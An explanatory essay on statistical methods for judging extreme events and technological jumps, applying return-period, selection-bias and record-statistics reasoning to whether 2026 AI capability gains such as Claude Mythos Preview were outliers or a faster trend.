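In late June 2021, a heatwave broke temperature records across the northwestern United States and western Canada by several degrees. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, studied an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The average temperature over this area peaked at 39.7°C, compared with a previous record of 34.0°C. They used a GEV distribution that shifts as the world warms and tried three ways of treating the event.

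Studies prompted by an extreme event usually leave that event out of the data. In one heatwave study, the data up to 2020 fitted very well with a shape parameter ξ of about −0.4, which implies an upper limit on temperature. The estimated limit was 35.5°C, with a margin of error of 1.3°C, so the heatwave was apparently impossible.

They then excluded the 2021 value from the data but rejected every fit with an upper limit below 39.7°C. This raised ξ to about −0.2 and made the fit to earlier years noticeably worse, but the return period was still at least 10,000 years.

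Finally, they included the event, which gave a return period of about 1,000 years with a lower bound of about 100. They adopted this figure, although they found none of the three treatments fully satisfying. Including the event is easier to defend because they had set the area's boundaries by population and terrain, not by where the heat was most extreme. But they had chosen the general region because of the heatwave. Including the event also assumes that it came from the same distribution as earlier heatwaves. They acknowledge that feedbacks absent from earlier heatwaves may have amplified this one, which would make the estimate invalid.

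Later work traced part of the problem to short records. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023), in *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records*, tested the method on climate simulations. They used 84 runs of one climate model and 90 of another to find the true 100-year temperature, then estimated it from 71 years of a single run. Such short records tend to make rare heat look rarer than it is, and Zeder et al. (2023), in *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, found that this bias has grown as the climate has warmed. Including the event that prompted the study did not remove the bias, and Bayesian estimation only reduced it.

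Researchers can use data from more places when they can't get more years of data. *Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) proposes analyzing 470 weather stations together and modeling how a single heatwave affects many of them. Kagan and Jackson pooled data from subduction zones for a similar reason.

### Allowing for the decision to start a study

Barlow and her co-authors propose a correction that keeps the event but allows for its role in prompting the study. Suppose an analyst starts work once a value exceeds a threshold c. If f(x) is the probability density and F(c) is the chance that a value stays below c, the corrected likelihood uses

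- f(x)/F(c) for each earlier observation, and
- f(x)/[1 − F(c)] for the final one.

The final value was bound to exceed c, so the fact that it did is not evidence of a heavy tail, though the amount by which it exceeded c still counts as evidence.

In *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, Miralles and Davison (2023) applied this correction to the Vargas rainfall and to the 2021 temperature at Portland's airport. For Vargas, they estimated the 100-year level from the first two decades of data and assumed that the first day above it would have prompted a study. The table gives return periods in years, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

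| Treatment of the event | Vargas, 1999 | Portland, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Included | 464 (352–647) | 736 (147–5,744) |
| Included, with the correction | 882 (597–1,447) | 1,830 (183–16,987) |
| Left out | 1,207 (766–2,182) | Infinite |

Leaving out the Vargas event makes the return period 2.6 times as long as including it, and the two intervals do not overlap, so an interval from either treatment alone understates the uncertainty. The choice of model matters about as much. The earlier figure of 250 years, also from Miralles and Davison, includes the event too, but it uses yearly maxima instead of all days with more than 12 mm of rain.

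Including the event can also change an estimated trend. When Miralles and Davison included the Portland heatwave, they estimated that warming since 1951 had made temperatures above the old record 3.3 times as likely, compared with 1.4 times when they left it out.

The correction's main weakness is that analysts seldom set a threshold in advance, so they have to guess it afterwards. For the Lune, Barlow and her co-authors tried thresholds between the previous highest flow and the 2015 flow, and the width of the 95% interval for the 200-year flow varied by a factor of 14. Even with a known threshold, one event gives little information about its own return period. In simulations by Miralles and Davison, estimates for an event with a true return period of 1,000 years could easily fall anywhere from 250 to 4,000 years. They advise against quoting a return period for the event that prompted a study,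 or at least against doing so without its uncertainty.

The size of the bias also depends on how people decide that an event is extreme. If they compare each new value with an estimate from the earlier data rather than a fixed level, including the event causes no bias in the exponential case. In simulations with GEV data, including it caused a small upward bias, while leaving it out caused a larger downward one. AI forecasters usually notice a model because it beats the trend fitted to earlier models, which is closer to comparing it with an estimate than with a fixed level. Someone who follows a single capability index therefore has good reason to include the jump.

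Another, more basic argument for including the event is that the ordinary likelihood is the same whether the analyst fixed the length of the record in advance or stopped because of an extreme value, as Barlow and her co-authors show. A Bayesian with a given prior therefore reaches the same posterior either way. This is compatible with the bias they found, because bias is an average over repeated studies of one true distribution, whereas a posterior describes what one record implies about many possible distributions. But the argument applies only if the analyst uses all the relevant data, and someone who picks one record out of many because it contains an extreme event does not.

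### How many places could have had the event?

The 2021 heatwave covered about 1.5% of the world's land, so Philip and her co-authors reasoned that there are roughly 60 separate areas where a similar one could have happened. If each area has one every 1,000 years, one happens somewhere in the world about every 15 years.

In general, if each of S independent series has an event with a return period of m years, the return period for an event in at least one of them is

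1 / [1 − (1 − 1/m)^S],

which is close to m/S when m is much larger than S. Neighboring places often have their extremes together, so S should be the equivalent number of *independent* series. Miralles and Davison estimated that two weather stations in northwestern India counted as 1.43 independent ones. A heatwave with a return period of 51 years at one station therefore had a return period of about 36 years for the pair.

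An extreme event has far more opportunities to occur when the area considered is larger and the event is shorter. Van Loon and Thompson (2023), in *Comparing Local Versus Hemispheric Perspectives of Extreme Heat Events*, found that heat expected less than once a century at a given place occurs somewhere in the Northern Hemisphere about every ten days.

This reasoning shows whether an event should count against a model, but it doesn't change the risk in any one place, so a city planner in Portland still needs the local return period. It also can't make a badly wrong model plausible. With 10,000 independent rain gauges, a 17-million-year rainfall would still occur somewhere among them only once every 1,700 years on average. If a model sets an upper limit, an event above that limit remains impossible under the model however many places one counts.

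### One jump among 30 AI series

People who follow AI watch many benchmarks, several capability indices and the release histories of a number of companies. The series that jumps gets the attention. Suppose there are 30 roughly independent series, and each has a 1% chance in any year of a jump of a given size with no change in the underlying pace of progress. The chance that at least one of them jumps in a year is

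1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

Across 30 independent series, a jump with a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance in each would appear somewhere about every four years, and the chance of seeing at least one within three years is about 60%. If the series overlap so much that they amount to only 10 independent ones, the chance of seeing at least one in a given year falls to about 10%. But companies choose which results to feature when they release a model, so the number of series that could have jumped may be larger than the number they publish. A one-in-a-million jump would still be surprising, because 30 independent series would produce one only about once in 33,000 years.

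The best remedy is to count the series that did not jump as well. Suppose a general speed-up in AI progress would raise each series' yearly chance of a jump from 1% to 5%. A forecaster who looks only at the series that jumped would use a likelihood ratio of 5. With all 30 independent series included, the ratio depends on how many of them jumped:

| Number of series that jumped | Likelihood ratio for a general speed-up |
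|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 41 |

A forecaster who started with a 10% probability of a speed-up should move to about 14% after a single jump, not to 36%. Three independent jumps would raise the probability to about 82%. But if one new model caused three jumps by scoring well on similar benchmarks, they should count as roughly one.

A claim that one particular company has sped up needs a different calculation. If the companies' rates of progress are unrelated, the lack of jumps elsewhere is not evidence about the company that had one, and the ratio of 5 applies to that company. The forecaster must then start with the probability they gave, before the jump, that this company had sped up, which may be low if they had no earlier reason to single it out.

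## How common are large jumps in technology and AI, and on what scale are they measured?

The last example assumed that each AI series has a 1% chance of a jump in any year. To replace that assumption with a real figure, a forecaster needs to know how often progress has jumped ahead of its trend. Between 2015 and 2020, the research group AI Impacts collected historical cases to find out.

### Measuring a jump in years

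AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years early it arrived, given the previous rate of progress. In an example from its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a quantity growing by two units a year reaches 600, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the real case of suspension bridges, whose record span grew by 3.8 meters a year between 1826 and 1929. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 meters, or more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

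The group examined 38 trends (an introduction to the results says 37) and counted every jump worth more than ten years. It called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier data. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century, and that another 53 produced smaller or less robust ones. Seven of the ten were:

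| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
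| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The other three were the Pyramid of Djoser, the second transatlantic cable and the George Washington Bridge.

Some of these jumps were outliers and others began a faster trend. On many measures, shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern*. By contrast, the record superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin per year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin per year afterwards. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She suggests that a jump therefore makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

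There are two reasons to discount this connection. The 38 trends contained 88 jumps, so most jumps may have had no such change alongside them. The method also creates part of the connection. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, researchers usually waited for the third point of a faster trend before adopting the new rate. The first points of a sufficiently fast new trend would therefore count as jumps.

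A jump on one measure can also come from steady progress on another. The first plane to cross the Atlantic non-stop was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years, but none could set an Atlantic record until its range reached about 1,600 miles. Someone who followed the speed and range of planes could have anticipated the jump.

### Why the sample is a poor guide to ordinary trends

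AI Impacts worked from around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and warns that its sample is heavily biased toward large jumps. It treats the rates of jumps it found as a loose upper bound on the rates for similar technologies.

Sparse early data create false jumps. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear more than a thousand years ahead of their time, probably because records of earlier machines are missing. Long stretches of poor data can also hide real jumps and make the yearly rate of jumps look too low.

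Many of the measures were not what engineers were mainly trying to improve. The Paris Gun, for example, set an altitude record, but the German army built it to frighten a distant city. Features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer in measures that more people are working directly to improve. If they are, general AI capability should be less prone to jumps than most of the sample, since companies spend enormous sums on it. Neither of the study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

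The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher extrapolates. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing exponentially. Warships of the period fit a steeper, hyperbolic curve better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

### Turning the cases into a base rate

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere reduced the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 12 of them had a big jump and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust one. That leaves 4 in 50, which he rounded up to 10%. A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had studied eight of the 50, nearly all of which Sempere had rated as plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three.

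Among technologies that had a big jump, the average wait was 88 years, so Sempere estimates a 1% chance per year for a technology that will jump at some point. For AI, he raises the chance of a big jump at some point to 30% and the yearly chance, if AI will have one, to 2%. He says he made both adjustments by judgment.

Smaller gains are far more common. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracked 204 capabilities of electronic components, such as memory speed, using 1.7 million product records. Gains exceeded 26% in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11% of them.

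The table converts these rates into the chance of at least one jump in ten years, assuming a constant rate.

| Basis | What counts as a jump | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 0.1% per year | A robust century of progress | 1% |
| AI Impacts, 1.4% per data point, two points a year | A robust century of progress | 25% |
| AI Impacts, 1.4% per data point, ten points a year | A robust century of progress | 76% |
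| Sempere, any technology | A large, robust jump | 1% |
| Sempere, adjusted for AI | A large, robust jump | 5.5% |
| M'Hamdi and Jeong, 11% per year | A gain of more than 26% | 69% |

The first three rows use the same historical cases but differ because data points in AI arrive every few weeks or months, while many of the historical ones are years or decades apart. For jumps as large as a century of progress, the yearly rate is the safer choice, since publishing results more often doesn't create more progress. The rate per data point would be better only if each AI release involved as much new invention as a record-breaking ship or bridge.

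Even the yearly rate is for jumps much larger than those few AI forecasters ask about. The smallest jump that AI Impacts counts is ten years of progress at once. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days doubles about 28 times in ten years, so a jump of that size would raise a time horizon of five hours to more than a billion hours. By the same method, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours arrived roughly three months early. A base rate for jumps of a few months has to come from AI data.

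The historical cases provide some evidence about the tail. Of the 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 exceeded a century. If the sizes follow a power law, 10^(−α) = 39/88, which gives a tail exponent α of about 0.35. This tail is far heavier than the one for terrorist attacks, where α was about 1.4. But measuring jumps in years exaggerates the tail, because the gain is divided by the old rate of progress, and a rate close to zero can turn a modest gain into millennia. The Eiffel Tower counts as a jump of about 10,000 years largely because record heights had hardly risen since the pyramids.

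M'Hamdi and Jeong also looked at what happened after large gains in 29 of the capabilities. Of 63 episodes of rapid improvement, 49 lasted a single year, and the first year supplied an average of 79% of the gain over three years. This looks more like level shifts than slope changes, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because each three-year window starts with a large gain by construction. Also, if gains came independently with an 11% chance each year, 89% of episodes would last only one year anyway.

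### Do a few innovations account for most AI progress?

The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in a few large packages instead of many small ones. A team that made one of these large advances could get far ahead of its rivals. One way to look for lumps is to break down gains in algorithmic efficiency, which are reductions in the computing power needed to match an older method's results.

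Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular innovations by training small models with and without each one. Most innovations that help equally at every scale improved efficiency by less than a factor of 1.5. Together, all the changes they tested made small models 7.9 times more efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

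Two changes were worth much more at large scale. In the first, developers replaced an older design called the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time, with the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In the second, they adopted the "Chinchilla" rule, which uses more training data for a model of a given size. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the gains to the computing power of 2023:

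| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold. None of the trained models had more than 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the extrapolation is long, and small changes in the fitted curves affect the total. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a total of 6,930-fold for the same kind of reconstruction, but attributes only about 2.6-fold to changes that work equally well at every scale. The study leaves out innovations after 2023 and the training methods behind reasoning models.

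The Transformer, the largest innovation, did not produce an equally large jump at the frontier. Its estimated advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold at the computing power of 2017 and grew as developers built larger models, so much of the gain arrived gradually as computing power increased. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same conclusion for automated research: if better algorithms help only at large scale, a leap in their quality can't produce an equally large leap in capability until developers have enough computing power. A developer that already had the computing power could get the gain much faster.

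Other work also finds that computing power smooths progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that computing power at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over its sample, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers added a factor of 7.5. But the computing power needed to reach a given capability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61. When an unusually efficient developer scales up, its model could look like a jump even if the field's overall pace has not changed.

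*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes an earlier survey by Grace of algorithms outside language modeling, in fields such as chess and physics simulation. Grace found mostly incremental improvements that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years.

The evidence suggests that AI innovations vary greatly in value, but two dominant changes are too few to estimate a tail exponent. How extreme a jump looks also depends on whether gains are measured as multiples or as logarithms. A 352-fold gain is 95 times as large as a 3.7-fold gain, but its logarithm is only 4.5 times as large. If the gains followed a power law, their logarithms would have a thin tail. The same is true of earthquakes, whose energy follows a power law and whose magnitude is a logarithmic measure of that energy.

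Converting an efficiency gain into years is just as uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of efficiency growth from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A tenfold improvement would be about two years of progress at the lowest rate and seven months at the highest rate.

### A jump has a size only on an interval scale

On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal amounts. Temperature in Celsius is an example, because warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30. Benchmark scores show which of two models did better on a test, but going from 20% to 30% may not take the same gain in capability as going from 80% to 90%. Without an interval scale, a forecaster can say that a model set a record but not how big the jump in capability was.

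Suppose a company releases four models at equal intervals and gives them a test in which most tasks take people between four and eight hours. The log-odds of a score p are ln[p/(1 − p)], which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

| Model | Test score | Log-odds | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | −2.9 | 1 hour |
| B | 10% | −2.2 | 2 hours |
| C | 20% | −1.4 | 4 hours |
| D | 60% | 0.4 | 8 hours |

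Model D gained four times as much as model C in raw score and about 2.2 times as much in log-odds, but on a logarithmic scale of time horizon it gained the same amount as every model before it. Whether the release counts as a large jump therefore depends on the scale. Published results can differ in the same way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a one-year gain of 67.3 percentage points on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, alongside a time horizon that doubled about every seven months.

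Using a logarithmic scale is also a choice. Measured in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to 12, was larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Few people would describe a version update that way, which is a reason to prefer the logarithm, but that reason rests on intuition about what capability is.

The ECI has the same problem. Its formula assumes that every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. If we replace each capability score C with e^(C/20) and adjust the formula to compensate, every predicted benchmark score stays the same, so no benchmark result can show which scale is right. But a steady rise of 15 points a year on the original scale becomes more than a doubling every year on the new one. Whether a chart shows a level shift or a slope change can therefore depend on which scale we choose by convention.

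The choice of measure also affects comparisons between developers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares frontier models with the best models that a small fixed budget can buy. The gap shrinks when measured by how well models predict text, but it keeps growing on other measures.

A forecaster can measure a jump by how long other developers take to match it, because neither the order of the models nor their dates depend on the scale. By that measure the *Great Eastern* was about forty years ahead, whichever curve ship sizes followed. But nobody knows how long the delay will be on the day of the jump, and a long delay may only mean that rivals weren't trying.

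An earlier dispute over "emergent" abilities raised the same issue. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew, but critics argued that the tests made them look sudden. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 1% to 12% and then to 36%. Steady improvement looks abrupt because the test gives no partial credit, just as the Atlantic speed record excluded planes that couldn't make the crossing. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the question as still debated but notes that capability keeps improving on either view. The sudden rise is still real for someone who needs the whole task done, even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

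### Judging a scale by what it predicts

Forecasters can still choose between scales by testing which one gives better predictions. Suppose the leading ECI score rose from 130 to 145 over the past year. Extending a straight line in ECI points gives 160 next year. Extending a straight line in e^(C/20), where C is the ECI score, gives about 153.5 when converted back to ECI points. If the next score is close to 160, the ordinary ECI scale forecast better, even though both scales fit every past benchmark result equally well.

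Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly fits several curves to each of four capability measures and tests how well each curve predicts data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. These three results are not fully independent, because developers introduced many tests of reasoning at about the same time as reasoning models, which could have steepened several measures at once.

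Good predictions show that a scale makes progress regular enough to extrapolate, though they don't prove that equal steps on it are equal gains in ability. That regularity is all a forecaster needs to call a new score surprising. This is a good answer to the claim that jump sizes are meaningless, as long as the forecaster names the scale and doesn't treat a jump on it as a jump in usefulness or danger. The scale also has to keep producing good predictions, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its own forecasts would have underestimated the latest year of progress. It also rated the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as nearly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, contrary to most people's impressions.

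### The frontier as a series of records

A frontier line connects records, which are results that beat all earlier ones. If attempts were independent draws from an unchanging distribution, the nth attempt would set a record with probability 1/n. A hundred attempts would produce about five records, and a thousand would produce seven or eight.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) analyzes 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks. Records were more common than the 1/n rule predicts, but they became rarer as attempts accumulated. Waits between records were heavy-tailed, with α between 1 and 2. Records also clustered, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next was likely to take.

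Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which each attempt either starts from scratch or refines one component of the best existing solution. After a successful refinement, the search moves to another component, which may be easier to improve, so one record tends to lead to others. A quick run of records is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting speed-up than it would be if records came independently. The study measures waits in attempts instead of months, and it doesn't cover the size of each gain.

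Records are also biased upward, because a model can take the lead through luck as well as ability. Suppose ten models have the same true capability and each score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best score will be about 3 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applies this to developers that test many private versions of a model and publish the best. For N identical versions with a measurement error of σ, it puts the bias at σ√(2 ln N), or 17.7 rating points for 50 versions on one popular leaderboard. That formula gives an upper limit, and the exact average for 50 versions is about 14 points. *Inventing a coin-flip classifier* (2023) points out that among enough programs that answer at random, the best will look impressive. With 1,000 such programs and 100 yes-or-no questions, the top score would be about 66%.

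*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the bias in the top score on 14 benchmarks by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks and ranking the models again. The top score was too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. In a separate check, the paper used half of each benchmark's tasks to rank the models and the other half to score them again. Correcting for the bias reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

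This bias grows with the number of close competitors, so it can also affect the slope of the frontier line. With an error of 2 points, going from five equally capable models to 20 raises the expected top score by about 1.4 points, even if no model has improved. If that increase happened within a year, a trend of 15 points a year could appear to speed up by nearly 10%.

This kind of luck matters most when several models are nearly tied. It can explain many small records, but a model that beats its closest rival by many times the measurement error probably didn't take the lead by chance. A flawed test or tuning the model to the benchmark could still inflate such a score, and the correction Xu and colleagues propose would not detect either problem.

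## Were the AI jumps of 2026 outliers or a faster trend?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company gave access only to selected partners. The model also scored well above the earlier trend on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. The eight months of data since then help show whether this jump was an outlier, a level shift or part of a faster trend.

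### The jump in April

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview compares the slopes before and after three breakpoints, one at each of the three models that preceded it. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The Opus 4.6 result depends on two models released two months apart, so an error of 2 points in the Mythos Preview score would change the later slope by about 12 points a year.

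To put error bars on the scores, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that contained 95% of the results. This range is probably too narrow, because any two subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the refits vary less than fits to entirely new benchmarks would. If the benchmarks are like independent draws from a larger pool, the true standard error is about twice the spread among the refits. Anthropic found the slope ratio fairly stable when it removed whole families of benchmarks, but still named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

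Every new model might look like a break in the trend when it first appears. To check for this, Anthropic repeated the fit for each past release date, using only the data available on that date. The system card doesn't give the results. It concludes that Mythos Preview appears to be above the trend, with large error bars, and that nobody could yet know whether later models would keep up the pace.

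METR's time horizon estimates did not settle the question. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. Whether 16 hours was a jump depends on which earlier model is used to project the trend. With the usual doubling time of 131 days, the projection for early April is about ten hours when starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, but nearly 17 when starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

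### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The steeper slope suggested that AI might have already doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic gave four reasons for rejecting that explanation.

The most direct reason was that the people responsible for the gains said in interviews that earlier AI models had not helped them significantly. Anthropic admitted that this was also the hardest reason to support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive. It also pointed out that a slope measured up to Mythos Preview reflects the help researchers had from earlier models. Any help from Mythos Preview itself would show up only in its successors.

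The third reason concerns productivity. In a survey, technical staff estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If progress is proportional to research output raised to a power β, this makes β equal to ln 2/ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift speeds progress up by only 30%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold uplift would speed progress up by about 75%. That implies a β of 0.40, so an uplift of less than sixfold would double progress. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends heavily on β, which is hard to measure.

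Anthropic checked early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, and in some cases the model had competently carried out a human's plan. The company concedes that checking only the positive reports biases this evidence.

These reasons concern the cause of the jump and give little evidence about whether it was an outlier or the start of a faster trend. A human discovery could produce a single step or a method that keeps yielding gains for years.

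### Opus 4.7 lands on the old line

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. The company had fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, or about five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, well within the error.

If we treat Opus 4.7 as the next score in the same series, its result is good evidence that the earlier jump was an outlier. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the old line. With measurement noise of 2 points, as in the earlier worked example, that score is about 16 times as probable if the series had returned to the old line as it is if the whole series had shifted up by 5.8 points.

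But the two models belong to different product lines, and Mythos Preview was reportedly the larger. A smaller model scoring on the old trend doesn't show that the next large one will. It is better evidence about what caused the jump, because a general improvement in training methods should have raised both models' scores, whereas greater size would have raised only Mythos Preview's. It is almost no evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out.

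Opus 4.7 also did not change Anthropic's slope ratio, because it did not advance the company's frontier. That spring, one commentator concluded that the jump was probably an outlier, perhaps the result of an unusually large training run, but still expected progress to be faster than before.

### The trend had already bent once

In the same month, Epoch AI published its comparison of growth curves for four public measures of capability. It fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest was a single straight line and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Between them were a line with at most one break, several smooth curves that steepen over time, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all others. (Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.)

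Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest data, used it to predict later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months, a period it had chosen in advance. The pair of lines did best on the three measures that showed acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the data do not determine the rate precisely. Reasoning models jumped once in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, which combines a level shift with a slope change.

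A single straight line best fit the fourth measure, which is based on a set of machine-learning tasks, WeirdML. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. The three measures that did accelerate lean toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

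Testing on later data guards against curves that fit the past too closely, but it can't fully correct for hindsight in choosing which curves to test. Epoch AI included separate lines for reasoning models when it already knew that those models had done unusually well. The date of the break is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put it in April 2024 for the ECI, with growth 90% faster afterwards, and in October 2024 for the time horizon, with growth 40% faster.

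The 2024 break shows that AI trends can change slope. A forecaster who saw Mythos Preview's jump in April therefore had reason to give a second slope change a non-negligible prior probability.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. It published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

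Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the formal interval. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the drop, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, if progress doubled, as METR thinks likely, AI made it about 80% faster. At the low end of METR's plausible range, a 1.3-fold speedup, AI made progress about 24% faster, and at the high end, a 3-fold speedup, about 160% faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck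 that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

This is consistent with what Anthropic wrote in April. Anthropic was explaining the gains that went into Mythos Preview, while METR's 80% refers to October 2026, when researchers had been using Mythos-class models for months. METR also agrees that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying it could help competitors. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report also redacts one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation, revealing only that it is a factor other than AI. Readers therefore have to treat the estimate as the opinion of well-informed people who do not claim to be sure of it. In its *Review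 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also questioned the company's own assessment. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July 2026 models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### What the unreleased models added

METR's chart of AECI scores includes several models that Anthropic had not released. These models matter because in April a one-time jump and a faster trend predicted almost the same score.

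If the old pace was 15 points a year, a slope 1.9 times as steep would add 13.5 points a year. If the steeper slope began in October 2025, it would put a model nearly 7 points above the old line by April 2026. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. The table shows how the predictions diverge over the next six months. Its last row combines the April step with a milder change of slope.

| Reading | Points above old line, April 2026 | Points above old line, October 2026 |
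|---|---|---|
| Level shift in April | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Slope 1.9 times as steep from October 2025 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Level shift in April, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 5.8 | 10.5 |

With noise of 2 points, a single October score of 13.5 would favor the steeper slope over a pure level shift by more than 1,000 to 1, but over the combination by only about 3 to 1. METR rejected the idea that there had been only a jump because the later models, released and unreleased, scored further and further above the old trend line.

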